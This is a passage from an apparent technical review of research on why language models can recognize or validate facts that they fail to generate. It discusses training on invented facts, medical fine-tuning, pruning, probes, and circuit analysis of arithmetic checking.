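The drop for Qwen could easily be due to chance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried all 23 other ways of assigning the four letters to the options and ruled out a simple preference for one position. But shuffling raised Gemma 3 4B to about its free-text accuracy, so the original arrangement had lowered its score. When the two formats produced different answers, most were only one level of urgency apart.

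Other false rejections may have causes inside the network. ChatGPT's rejection of 7 + 8 = 15, for instance, could come from the circuits that check sums. Similarly, people sometimes fail to recognize a word that they can recall.

### How often newer models reject what they can recall

The 60 to 70 questions on which GPT-4 failed to accept its own right answer come from a 2023 study. Most results for newer models are averages, which give only an upper limit on the number of generation-only facts. In the tests of index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers by Davidson and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 18% of the true values, so at most 18% of the facts are generation-only, and possibly none are. The limit is also 18% for GPT 5.4, and it is 11% for Gemini 3 Flash.

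The film and novel test by Dutta and colleagues suggests lower rates, at least for facts that a model picks itself. Across all its statements, including those it had written to be false, GPT-5 contradicted its own labels less than 3% of the time.

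## Experiments that change one ability and not the other

The same-fact tests described so far use finished models without changing them. When a model recognizes a fact that it cannot generate, the cause may be how often its training text mentioned the fact, how hard the answer is to write, or how easy the distractors are. An experimenter can separate some of these causes by changing the model. If the experimenter trains the model on an invented fact, the model can have learned it only from those training sentences. If the model answers the same questions before and after the change, each question serves as its own control, because its wording, answer and distractors stay the same.

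Open questions and yes/no questions may respond differently to the same loss of knowledge. Suppose a change to the model erases 60 of 100 facts. Accuracy on open questions falls from 100% to 40%, but accuracy on a balanced yes/no test falls only to 70%, because the model still guesses right half the time on the facts it has lost. Its ability to recognize facts then looks twice as robust as its ability to generate them, although it has lost the same facts in both forms.

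### Teaching models invented facts

Davidson and colleagues used language models to invent 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories such as medicine, politics and religion. One invented fact is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. For each fact, they produced ten differently worded training sentences. They then trained eight open models on these sentences, using one smaller model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and one larger model (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The training text contained no questions about the facts.

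After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked every model to name the cure and to judge Hoibalbali as a candidate answer. They asked the second question twice, once asking if the answer was correct and once if it was incorrect, so a model that always replies "True" gets only half of these right.

All eight models learned to validate the facts before they could generate them, and the order was much the same in each category. At some points in training, validation was well above chance while generation was still near zero, so the different chance levels cannot fully explain the gap. More training usually closed the gap, sooner in the larger models. Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, still had a gap when training ended.

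The training loss, which measures how improbable the training text is under the model, could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed. A calculation suggests why. If the probability of the right name rises from 0.001 to 0.20 while a wrong name stays at 0.30, the loss on that token falls by 5.3 (the natural logarithm of 200), but greedy decoding still produces the wrong name. A further rise to 0.35 lowers the loss by only 0.56, but greedy decoding now produces the right name.

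The false claims in this experiment pair an invented name with a real one, such as "Hoibalbali cures malaria." Davidson and colleagues chose these pairs because they are clearly false, whereas nothing determines whether an imaginary drug also cures a second imaginary disease. But a model could pass by accepting any claim that joins two names from the new sentences, without learning which drug goes with which disease. Swapping the answers of two invented facts of the same type would test whether the model does this.

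Another possible explanation is that the models had learned the facts but not how to produce them in reply to a question. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries, using only statements of the form "The capital of X is Y." One copy had already been trained on other countries in five forms, including questions and dialogues, while the other had seen those countries only in statements. Both copies could then correctly complete "The capital of X is" for nearly every new country. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen, the copy trained on five forms gave the right capital 97.7% of the time, and the other never did.

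The two copies had identical training on the new facts, so the difference must come from the earlier practice. Practice on wrong capitals still raised accuracy on the unseen prompt to 64%, and practice on currencies raised it to 90%. Giving the second copy four times as much training on the new facts left its accuracy at zero.

That last result suggests that something else caused most of the gap in Davidson and colleagues' experiment. Their models had extensive practice at answering questions before the experiment, and for most of them, more training on the statements alone closed the gap. An association that strengthens with repetition fits this pattern better than a missing skill does, although a missing skill may have contributed in models such as Phi-4 Mini.

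Davidson and colleagues also use their results to explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gain when Qwen-2 models filtered their own answers to factual questions. They suggest the models had seen those facts often enough for the gap to close. But the largest Qwen-2 model answered only about 41% of the questions correctly, so generation can't have caught up for most of the facts. The source of the wrong answers, discussed earlier, is a more likely reason for the small gain.

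### Further training on unrelated facts

Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 factual sentences from T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a database of facts. These sentences were unrelated to the invented facts and contained about as much text. This training began 0, 3, 6 or 12 passes after a model had acquired the invented facts.

Generation of the invented facts collapsed in every model. Validation declined more gradually and then leveled off, at a higher level in the larger models and in models that had trained longer on the facts before the switch. The loss on the original sentences rose as generation collapsed and kept rising after validation stabilized. A developer could therefore use the loss to detect the fall in generation, but not to estimate how much validation remained.

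Some of this contrast comes from the scoring, because Davidson and colleagues did not correct balanced accuracy for chance. They call the validation accuracy non-trivial, and the effects of model size and earlier training suggest that it reflects more than guessing. Validation may also partly measure the simpler skill of noticing familiar names, which a model might keep after losing the link between a particular drug and disease.

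### Replacing an answer with a new one

To update a fact, Davidson and colleagues rewrote all of its training sentences with a different answer and continued training on the new versions alone. The models then generated the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to validate the answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

Here the generator is right and the validator is wrong, so anyone using the validator to check for outdated information would be falsely reassured. Accepting both answers is also inconsistent when a question has only one right answer. The idealized agent described earlier divides its belief among competing answers, so it cannot consider two of them each more likely than not.

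Some questions have more than one right answer, though. One training sentence calls Hoibalbali "a cure" for Blue Striped Axzazari, so if later sentences name another drug, a careful reader might accept both. Facts such as who currently leads a party would make a stricter test if the questions specified the date.

Davidson and colleagues do not find the result surprising, because none of the new sentences states that the old answer no longer holds. They argue that most real text is similar, since news reports usually announce a change without explicitly denying what was true before. The validator may therefore still accept outdated answers after ordinary training.

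### Neighboring weeks on the Billboard chart

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effect in frontier models using the Billboard Hot 100, where the song at a given rank often changes from week to week. Models were less likely to reject a song that held the rank in a neighboring week than a random song from the top 10. The researchers measured this with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of rejecting a false claim. The regression used 14,950 verdicts from each of two models and controlled for the year of the chart.

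The table combines two of the regression's coefficients, one for using a song that held the same rank in a different week and one for how many weeks away that was. A value of 1 means the model rejects the song as readily as a random one.

| When the song held the rank | GPT 5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks earlier | 0.70 | 1.11 |
| 3 weeks earlier | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 1 week earlier | 0.40 | 0.51 |
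| 1 week later | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 3 weeks later | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 5 weeks later | 1.19 | 1.08 |

For example, if GPT 5.4 rejected a random song 80% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.40 would mean it rejected the previous week's song 62% of the time.

The table fits another explanation at least as well as the residual multi-verse state that Davidson and colleagues propose. A song at number three one week is likely to be near number three the next, so it is a more plausible wrong answer than a random song. This would make songs from earlier and later weeks about equally hard to reject, which is roughly what happens with Gemini 3 Flash. The target week's song could not have superseded songs from later weeks. GPT 5.4 finds earlier songs harder to reject than later ones, which fits the multi-verse interpretation better, but it also shows a large effect for the following week. Nobody outside the companies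 knows in what order the models saw the charts, so this test cannot separate updating from confusion between similar facts.

The experiments with invented facts are also limited because the models learned the facts after pretraining, from short sentences that stated each fact explicitly, unlike most text on the web. Davidson and colleagues expect the effects to be at least as strong in ordinary training data, and note that developers increasingly add knowledge in a stage between pretraining and assistant training. When they tested frontier models on index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers, they found the same order of learning, though the average gap mostly disappeared after they corrected for chance. No one has yet repeated the experiment by inserting the facts during pretraining.

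### Fine-tuning on medical exam questions

Developers often fine-tune a general model for one field, which can make its answers in other fields worse. Chen and colleagues studied this with MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows scores on tests outside the training task, before and after fine-tuning. Answers to the open questions count as correct only if they exactly match an accepted answer.

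| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, non-medical subjects (multiple choice) | 64.8 → 65.5 | 73.3 → 73.8 | 66.7 → 67.5 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 44.2 → 42.7 | 64.8 → 49.0 | 58.7 → 45.9 |
| TriviaQA (open) | 65.0 → 44.0 | 33.0 → 23.3 | 30.6 → 1.0 |
| PopQA (open) | 19.3 → 11.6 | 5.5 → 5.0 | 3.0 → 1.5 |

The paper's main example is Llama-3.1-8B, whose TriviaQA score fell from 65.03% to 43.95% while its MMLU scores rose slightly. The two Qwen models kept their MMLU scores but lost 13 to 16 points on TruthfulQA, which is also multiple choice. Qwen2.5-7B lost more points on TruthfulQA than on either open test. Medical fine-tuning therefore did not always leave recognition intact.

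Chen and colleagues point out that these comparisons don't test the same facts in both forms, since MMLU and TriviaQA cover different material. They then asked Llama-3.1-8B a set of TriviaQA questions in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. Exact-match accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy changed only slightly. The correct answer's first token was still the most probable token about as often as before.

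If the model is still just as likely to begin with the right word, many of its failures must come from what it writes afterward. Of the 300 failures described earlier, 77.3% were problems of format or length, which supports this. In one example, the fine-tuned model starts correctly but then adds an unnecessary explanation, as might be expected, since each training example paired the correct option with an explanation. The training gave the model practice at multiple-choice questions, but it also taught the model to write longer answers than trivia grading is designed for.

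If the answers with format problems were otherwise right, only about 4 of the 19 points lost on the matched questions reflect wrong or missing answers. Adding four solved examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 failures. Only 77.3% had format problems, so some of the other failures must have been recoverable too. Format problems probably also affect Qwen2.5-3B, whose exact-match score on TriviaQA fell to 1.0%. Its score on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words fell from 39.1% to 13.6%.

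To prevent these losses, Chen and colleagues devised a training method called Recall-Anchored Distillation, or RAD. During fine-tuning, the model also reads 10,000 passages of general text. A program runs each passage through the model with the LoRA matrices switched off, which gives the original model's next-token probabilities, and again with them switched on. The total loss is:

loss = L_medical + 1.5 × L_anchor

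L_anchor is the average difference between the two sets of probabilities over the second part of each passage. The difference at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where *p* is the fine-tuned model's probability for a possible next token and *q* is the original model's. The program caps each divergence at 5 so that a few positions cannot dominate the average. The method therefore penalizes the model for changing how it continues general text but leaves it free to learn the medical task.

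With RAD, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.62% on TriviaQA and 15.20% on PopQA, recovering 36% and 47% of what ordinary fine-tuning had lost. Its medical score also rose slightly. Ordinary training on the same passages, which makes their actual words more probable, reduced TriviaQA accuracy to 32.87%, so RAD's advantage must come from the original model's probabilities and not from the extra text. The researchers had removed passages containing the tests' questions or answers, so RAD is unlikely to have taught the model those facts.

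On TriviaQA, RAD raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 0.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5-3B's by 8 points. Exact matching also favors short answers, so the scores don't show whether RAD preserved memory or only the tendency to answer briefly.

### How training can hide an answer without changing its rank

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) interprets the errors a model makes after fine-tuning on new facts as forgetting of old facts. It measures this forgetting as the drop in accuracy on facts that the model already knew well and did not see during fine-tuning. This drop alone doesn't show whether the model has lost the correct answer or now ranks other answers above it.

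Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how the second kind of loss can arise. They trained a model on invented biographies in two sets, A and B, then on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in B. Recall of set A collapsed, partly returned even though the model never saw those people again, and then declined slowly. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly from the start.

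The researchers reproduced the collapse in a small network that links subjects to answers. The representations of all its subjects share a component, so learning a new fact also moves the representations of the subjects in old facts. If the new answers are all in one half of the vocabulary, these movements add up and favor every answer in that half.

Suppose that before the new training, the right answer to an old question has a score of 6, the best wrong answer in its half of the vocabulary has 4, and the best in the other half has 3. If the shift adds 5 to every score in the other half, the network will produce a wrong answer with a score of 8. But if it chooses from a multiple-choice list drawn only from the right answer's half, it will still pick the right answer, by 6 to 4. In the small network, most of the hidden facts still ranked first within their half when recall was at its lowest.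 If the list also included the answers whose scores the shift had raised, recognition would fail too.

The partial recovery depends on a normalization step that keeps the network's internal state at a fixed length. As the shared shift grows, the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another therefore shrinks. This helps with the new facts at first, because that part still points to wrong answers for them. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, so training reverses it. However, changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline. Palit and colleagues also restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing one direction from each weight update.

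This mechanism could explain some of the collapse that Davidson and colleagues observed during further training, and perhaps the genuine errors after medical fine-tuning. But it concerns how answers rank against one another, so it does not explain why a model would still answer yes/no questions correctly.

### Removing half of a model's weights

Pruning deletes weights without training the model on new data, so it cannot replace an answer with one learned from such data. Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B with WANDA, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights. At a sparsity of 0.5, WANDA deletes half of the weights. They did not retrain the model afterward.

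The experiment used 200 questions in each of nine languages from the TyDiQA dataset. Pruning damages performance in some languages much more than in others, which provided many failures to study. Open accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Each prompt contained a passage with the answer, so the experiment tests whether the model can find and state an answer more than whether it remembers one.

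The main comparison used only questions that the model answered correctly in both forms before pruning. In English, 12% of these became recognition-only after pruning. The table shows the rate for four of the other languages, along with the drop in accuracy on open questions with and without a solved example in the prompt.

| Language | Became recognition-only | Open accuracy lost, no example | Open accuracy lost, one example |
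|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Russian | 34% | 14.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 points | 7.5 points |

Lucky guesses cannot explain these rates. If models had guessed among four options on all the questions they got right only in the recognition form, they would have gotten about three times as many wrong in both forms, but Wen and colleagues found few such questions.

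The recognition test uses option scoring, so the model can pass whenever the wrong answer it now ranks above the right one is not among the options, as in the treaty example. The pruned model's probabilities suggest that this happened often. On the recognition-only questions, the right answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 out of 151,936 tokens.

Wen and colleagues contrast this with a median rank of 17 for questions the model already failed before pruning. Those questions were presumably harder from the start, so the contrast does not show what happens to an answer that pruning erases. A first token can also be uninformative. In the paper's main example, the model answers a question about when the Azores were discovered with "Around 1427" before pruning and "the 15th century" afterward. The right answer's first token is a form of "Around", so its rank of third is weak evidence about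 whether the model still favors 1427. The second answer is correct but less precise, and the grader marked it as a failure because it did not contain the text of the reference answer.

### Recovering the missing answers

If the right answer is still among the model's most probable answers, a wider search should find it. Wen and colleagues tried random sampling and beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step instead of one. They tested 100 questions per language and counted a question as recovered if any of five beams or any of ten samples contained the right answer.

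| Language, after pruning | Greedy decoding | Any of five beams | Any of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 36% | 49% | 57% |
| Russian | 28% | 49% | 60% |
| Swahili | 39% | 55% | 74% |

Across all nine languages, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer among ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Out of 900 questions, the pruned model failed about 82 more under greedy decoding and only about 6 more when given ten tries.

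Ten tries also give a model more chances to be right by luck, especially when it can copy different phrases from a passage, so the original model's failures serve as a baseline. Averaged over five repetitions, the original model recovered 19.5% of the questions it had failed when given ten samples, and the pruned model recovered 31.4% of its own failures. The difference suggests that the failures added by pruning were easier to recover than the original model's. A question counts as recovered if any of the ten samples is right, so a user would still need some way to pick out the right answer.

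One solved example also reduced the damage considerably in Arabic, Russian and Swahili. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the example may have helped by showing the expected format, as the four examples did after medical fine-tuning. Either way, the pruned model could still produce many of the answers it had failed to give without the example.

To check whether the recognition test was too easy, the researchers also replaced the distractors with answers spelled like the right one. The pruned model's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.1%, and the overall recognition-only rate barely changed, from 27.2% to 26.5%. As described earlier, lists without the right answer did not help the model write it, so the list format alone was not responsible. Since pruning mostly moved the right answer below a few competitors, adding those competitors to the list would be a more revealing test.

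Bengali and Telugu are exceptions to the pattern of easily recovered answers. Ten samples recovered only 12% of the pruned model's failures in each language, compared with 59% in Swahili. Bengali nevertheless had the highest recognition-only rate, and one example did little to reduce its loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that difficult tokenization may be partly responsible and that more of the loss may be genuine. If a word takes more tokens to write, the model has more chances to go wrong, even when the complete word still scores higher than three distractors.

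The effect of pruning also depended on model size within the Qwen3 family. In models smaller than 8 billion parameters, pruning reduced recognition at least as much as generation, after adjusting for their different starting points. Only the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models clearly kept recognition while losing generation. The researchers hypothesize that this is because larger models store information more redundantly. The size pattern does not hold across model families, because Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from another family, had a recognition-only rate of 49.6%. The rate was 38.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 31.9% for Qwen3-8B on a second dataset.

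WANDA uses sample text to determine which weights matter, and most of the experiments used English samples. Adding samples from all nine languages raised accuracy in both forms but barely changed the average difference between them, which stayed at 43.6 to 43.8 points. Relying on English samples had therefore made the damage worse but had not caused the gap.

### Whether generation is really more fragile

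Each of these three interventions usually either harmed generation more than recognition or improved generation later than recognition. But some of that difference would appear even if both abilities weakened equally, because the tests have different chance levels and a written answer may require several correct tokens. For example, if damage left each token of a five-token answer with a 95% chance of being correct, the whole answer would be correct only 77% of the time.

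Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, provide the broadest comparison that corrects for chance. They damaged eight models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) in seven ways, including WANDA, random noise and the removal of whole layers. The models answered questions from 16 tasks in four formats. One format used option scoring. In the other three, the model wrote the answer alone, inside a small piece of JSON, or twice with a comma between.

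For each task and format, they calculated how much of the original accuracy above chance remained. They then fitted this formula:

share remaining = exp(−n × h)

Here *h* is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task and format, and *n* is how fragile a particular task is in a particular format. Under random damage, writing the bare answer was typically 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it, and under compression it was 1.4 times as fragile. When compression leaves 80% of the ability to choose the answer, it leaves about 73% of the ability to write it (0.8 to the power of 1.4). When it leaves 50% of the ability to choose, it leaves about 38% of the ability to write. The difference is modest, and much smaller than many raw scores suggest.

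Even this result depends on how one corrects for chance. Some of the tasks list options or ask for yes or no, so a model can guess correctly even when it writes its answer. When Wang and Bagci set the chance level for all written answers to zero, choosing was more robust than writing in only five of the eight models, fewer than the minimum of seven they had specified in advance. They also recalculated 13 published rankings of which tasks damage affects most. In nine of them, the differences between tasks shrank, disappeared or reversed after they corrected for chance or compared tasks in the same format. In Shrestha and colleagues' study of layer pruning, for example, the gap between classification and generation roughly halved.

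Format requirements had a larger effect than the need to produce the answer. Under random damage, writing the answer in JSON was 2.5 times as fragile as choosing it, and writing it twice was 8 times as fragile. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-twice format broke the required template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. Medical fine-tuning produced the same kind of failure, and a strict grader rejected answers mainly because of their form. Format does not explain the whole gap, because writing the bare answer was still 1.45 times as fragile as choosing it when Wang and Bagci counted any response that contained the right answer.

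After the damage, a model tended to retain the capitals it had known that appeared more often with their country in a large sample of web text. When it gave a wrong capital, that capital was usually more common than the right one. Its yes/no answers also shifted toward whichever of the two words was more common, so damage can give a validator a new bias toward yes or no.

The RankAlign training described earlier harmed recognition rather than generation in two Llama models, which generated right answers about as well as before but came to reject nearly all of them. Together with the pruning results, this shows that an intervention can greatly reduce either score while leaving the other nearly unchanged. It does not show that models store the two abilities separately, because pruning can lower an open-question score just by moving the right answer from first place to third.

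## Evidence from inside the model

In the pruning experiments, the right answer often stayed near the top of the model's ranking even when the model no longer wrote it. Those rankings are computed from the last layer's output, but researchers can also examine earlier layers. For each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each token separately. The hidden state after the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token.

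### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs show. It defines a model's knowledge of a question, K, as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. K is 1 if every right answer, in every wording, scores higher than every wrong one.

The value of K depends on the scoring method. Two methods measure generation, one by the probability of the answer after the open question and the other by the same probability adjusted for length. A third uses a validator query, which scores a candidate answer by the probability that the model calls it correct. These three methods are external because they use only the model's output probabilities. The internal method is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's hidden state after it has processed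 the question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer is right.

One question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows the scores of six candidate answers for Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Right? | Answer probability | Validator | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
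| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and K is the fraction of those pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. By answer probability, "Volvo" outranks three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" outranks none, so K is 3/8. By the validator's scores, "Volvo Buses" outranks three wrong answers and "Volvo" outranks two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties do not count. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K is 1.

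A perfect K does not guarantee correct verdicts. The probe gives every candidate a probability below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject both right answers. The validator would accept both, but it would also accept the wrong answers "BMW" and "BMW Group".

The full study used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions on marriages, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, the researchers took the greedy answer and 1,000 random samples, then added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where it was missing. A larger model graded the answers.

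The probe had a higher average K than the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40% (an increase from 0.50 to 0.70 would be 40%). It was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

### What the external scores show

The validator's score was higher than both generation scores in all 12 combinations. This is a generator-validator gap on the same questions, and the control was strict because the wrong candidates were the model's own mistakes.

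But the same control puts the generation scores at a disadvantage. The wrong answers are on the list because the model tends to produce them, while many of the right ones are there only because the researchers added them. Answer probability will rank most of those added answers near the bottom. Random scores would give an average K of 0.5, which might be better than answer probability achieves, so outperforming answer probability does not by itself show that a validator recognizes the facts. Rare wordings such as "Volvo Buses" lower the generation scores further, and would do so even for the consistent agent described earlier.

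The 40% figure avoids this problem because it compares the probe with the best external method, which was always the validator. But the probe and the validator both measure recognition, one from hidden states and the other from the model's verdicts, so the gap between them does not measure how much more a model recognizes than it recalls.

### Right answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. When Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those without a correct sample. For 7.2% of all questions, the probe did this and the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

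An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples 95% of the time, so the model almost never generates these answers. Luck probably doesn't explain many of the cases where the right answer ranked first. The paper's counts for the marriage questions suggest an average of more than 200 different wrong answers per question, and a random ranking of one right answer and 200 wrong ones would put the right one first 0.5% of the time.

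All the samples came from a single wording of each question, so a different cue, such as the Wikipedia passages Calderon and colleagues used, might still have led the model to the answer.

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how much the probe could improve the model's answers. The table shows average accuracy for the three models.

| Answer chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
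| Most probable answer among the samples | 22.3% |
| Answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| A right answer whenever the samples include one | 44.3% |

Choosing among sampled answers by probe score gained 2.5 points over greedy decoding, out of a possible 23.1. When the samples included a right answer, the top-scoring sample was still wrong nearly half the time, which fits the earlier finding that models gain little from choosing among their own answers. The size of a model's measured knowledge gap was a poor guide to how many more questions it could answer. Gemma had the largest gap but gained only 1.0 point, while Llama had the smallest and gained 3.3.

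### What the probe may have learned from its labels

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions with labeled answers, so some of its success could come from the labels and not from the model. They took several precautions:

- They removed training questions that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse, since "Who is A married to?" reveals the answer to "Who is B married to?"
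- They chose types of questions with many possible answers, which are hard to guess.
- They trained only on questions that the model answered correctly, pairing its right answer with one of its own wrong ones. This was meant to teach the probe to compare answers to the same question, not to detect whether the model knows the answer at all.

The probe did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, which also suggests that it was not learning facts from the labels. It could not have ranked the unsampled answers first just by learning which answers the model gives high probability.

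The probe could still have learned cues that have little to do with the fact. In the Volvo example, a rule that prefers answers containing a word from the question would also rank all eight pairs correctly. Some of a model's wrong answers may be names that belong to nobody, and a probe might pick out a real person's name without any information about the marriage. To test for this, researchers could add real people from other questions as wrong candidates, or train a probe on the answers without the questions, as in the choices-only tests.

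The comparison with the validator is also uneven, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labeled examples and the validator had only a prompt. Training the validator on the same examples would show how much of the 40% comes from the training.

A probe that reads the hidden state after the model has received a candidate answer can show recognition but not recall, even if the probe is perfectly accurate. The words "Volvo Buses" may activate an association with the B58 that the question alone does not. To show recall, a probe would have to identify the answer from the hidden states before any candidate appears.

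### Information that a model does not use

More generally, probes do not show how the information they find affects the model's predictions, as *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) notes. Causal methods address this limit by changing part of the network and measuring the effect on its output.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) used both a probe and an intervention to study counting errors in Llama-3.2-1B. When asked how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten copies, the model answered 8. Yet a probe could read the right count almost perfectly from every layer after the initial embedding. Venkatesh found that an MLP block late in the network introduced the wrong answer, but switching it off did not restore the right one. The model still answered 8 for ten words, and for twelve words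 its answer changed from 8 to 16.

Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and then overwrites it. However, each extra word also made the prompt one token longer, so the probe may have detected the prompt's length, which a model can encode without using it as a count.

### Computing a sum and checking one

Causal methods give clearer evidence in a case where generation works and validation fails. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models word problems that required adding two single-digit numbers. The models had to judge whether a written solution to each problem was valid or invalid. Some solutions contained one wrong number, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Others repeated the wrong number, so Jane also ended up with 16 apples.

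All four models produced the right sum every time when completing the equation. The table shows how often they correctly judged both a wrong solution and a matching right one.

| Model | Only the sum wrong | Only the final answer wrong | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
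| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Random guessing would judge both solutions correctly 25% of the time. Three of the models did worse than that on repeated errors, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B strongly tended to call solutions with these errors valid.

To find the components responsible, Bertolazzi and colleagues used a fast approximation of activation patching. This method runs the model on two nearly identical prompts, copies one component's activity from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. The model's verdict on a solution depended heavily on what they call consistency heads, attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the written sum with those of the final answer. If the two numbers match, the solution passes this check, even if neither equals 5 + 8.

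The models compute the right sum mostly in higher layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the consistency heads used in the patching test are in layers 12 and 13, while a probe could recover the right sum only from later layers. Within a single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the check takes place before the sum is available.

The researchers then connected the two processes by adding the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum to layer 1 at the second digit. All the written sums begin with 1, so the error is in the second digit. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81%, apparently in percentage points, since a relative increase of 81% would bring it only to 22%. Two other models also improved greatly, but Llama-3.2-3B improved only modestly. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on solutions where only the sum was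 wrong did not fall much.

This is good evidence that at least three of the models had the information they needed but did not use it in their verdicts. Timing may not be the only reason, because the researchers could also read the sum moderately well from the middle layers of both Phi-3-Mini, which caught the most repeated errors, and Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught the fewest.

Bertolazzi and colleagues identified the checking components from prompts that the models had judged correctly, so these components may not explain the models' mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits, which are small sets of components meant to account for a behavior. When GPT-2 had to choose between two names, several circuits reproduced at least 97% of its right choices but only 11% to 42% of its wrong ones. The bridging experiment is more convincing than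 the circuits alone because it changed the verdicts on errors that the models had missed.

### How far arithmetic can stand in for facts

The models in the arithmetic study accepted wrong sums, whereas ChatGPT rejected a correct one, 7 + 8 = 15. The consistency heads therefore do not explain ChatGPT's error, or why GPT-4 rejected correct answers it had given to trivia questions.

Recalling a fact also works differently from adding. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied questions with several right answers, such as listing a country's cities. They found that attention passes along information about the subject, and MLPs then make the associated answers more probable. A yes/no question about a fact usually contains the candidate answer only once, so a consistency head would have no second copy to compare it with.

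The timing problem could still apply to facts. If a model retrieves a fact only in its upper layers, a check in lower layers cannot use it. Writing the answer down first would help, because the answer would then re-enter the network at the bottom layer. This remains a hypothesis, since Bertolazzi and colleagues tested only single-digit addition.

### How a model picks a letter

In multiple-choice questions, a model has to select an option and then produce its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) identified "Correct Letter" attention heads in Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, which seem to use both an option's place in the list and the letter itself. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses an artificial task to separate knowing the answer from handling the lettered format. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) reports that some heads match the question to the right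 option more reliably than the model's final answer does, so a model can make the correct match internally and still give the wrong letter.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined when Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B select an answer to a multiple-choice question. Using school science questions, they trained probes to identify the winning option from hidden states at the end of the option list and just before the model answers. They then shuffled the letters but kept the option texts in the same order.

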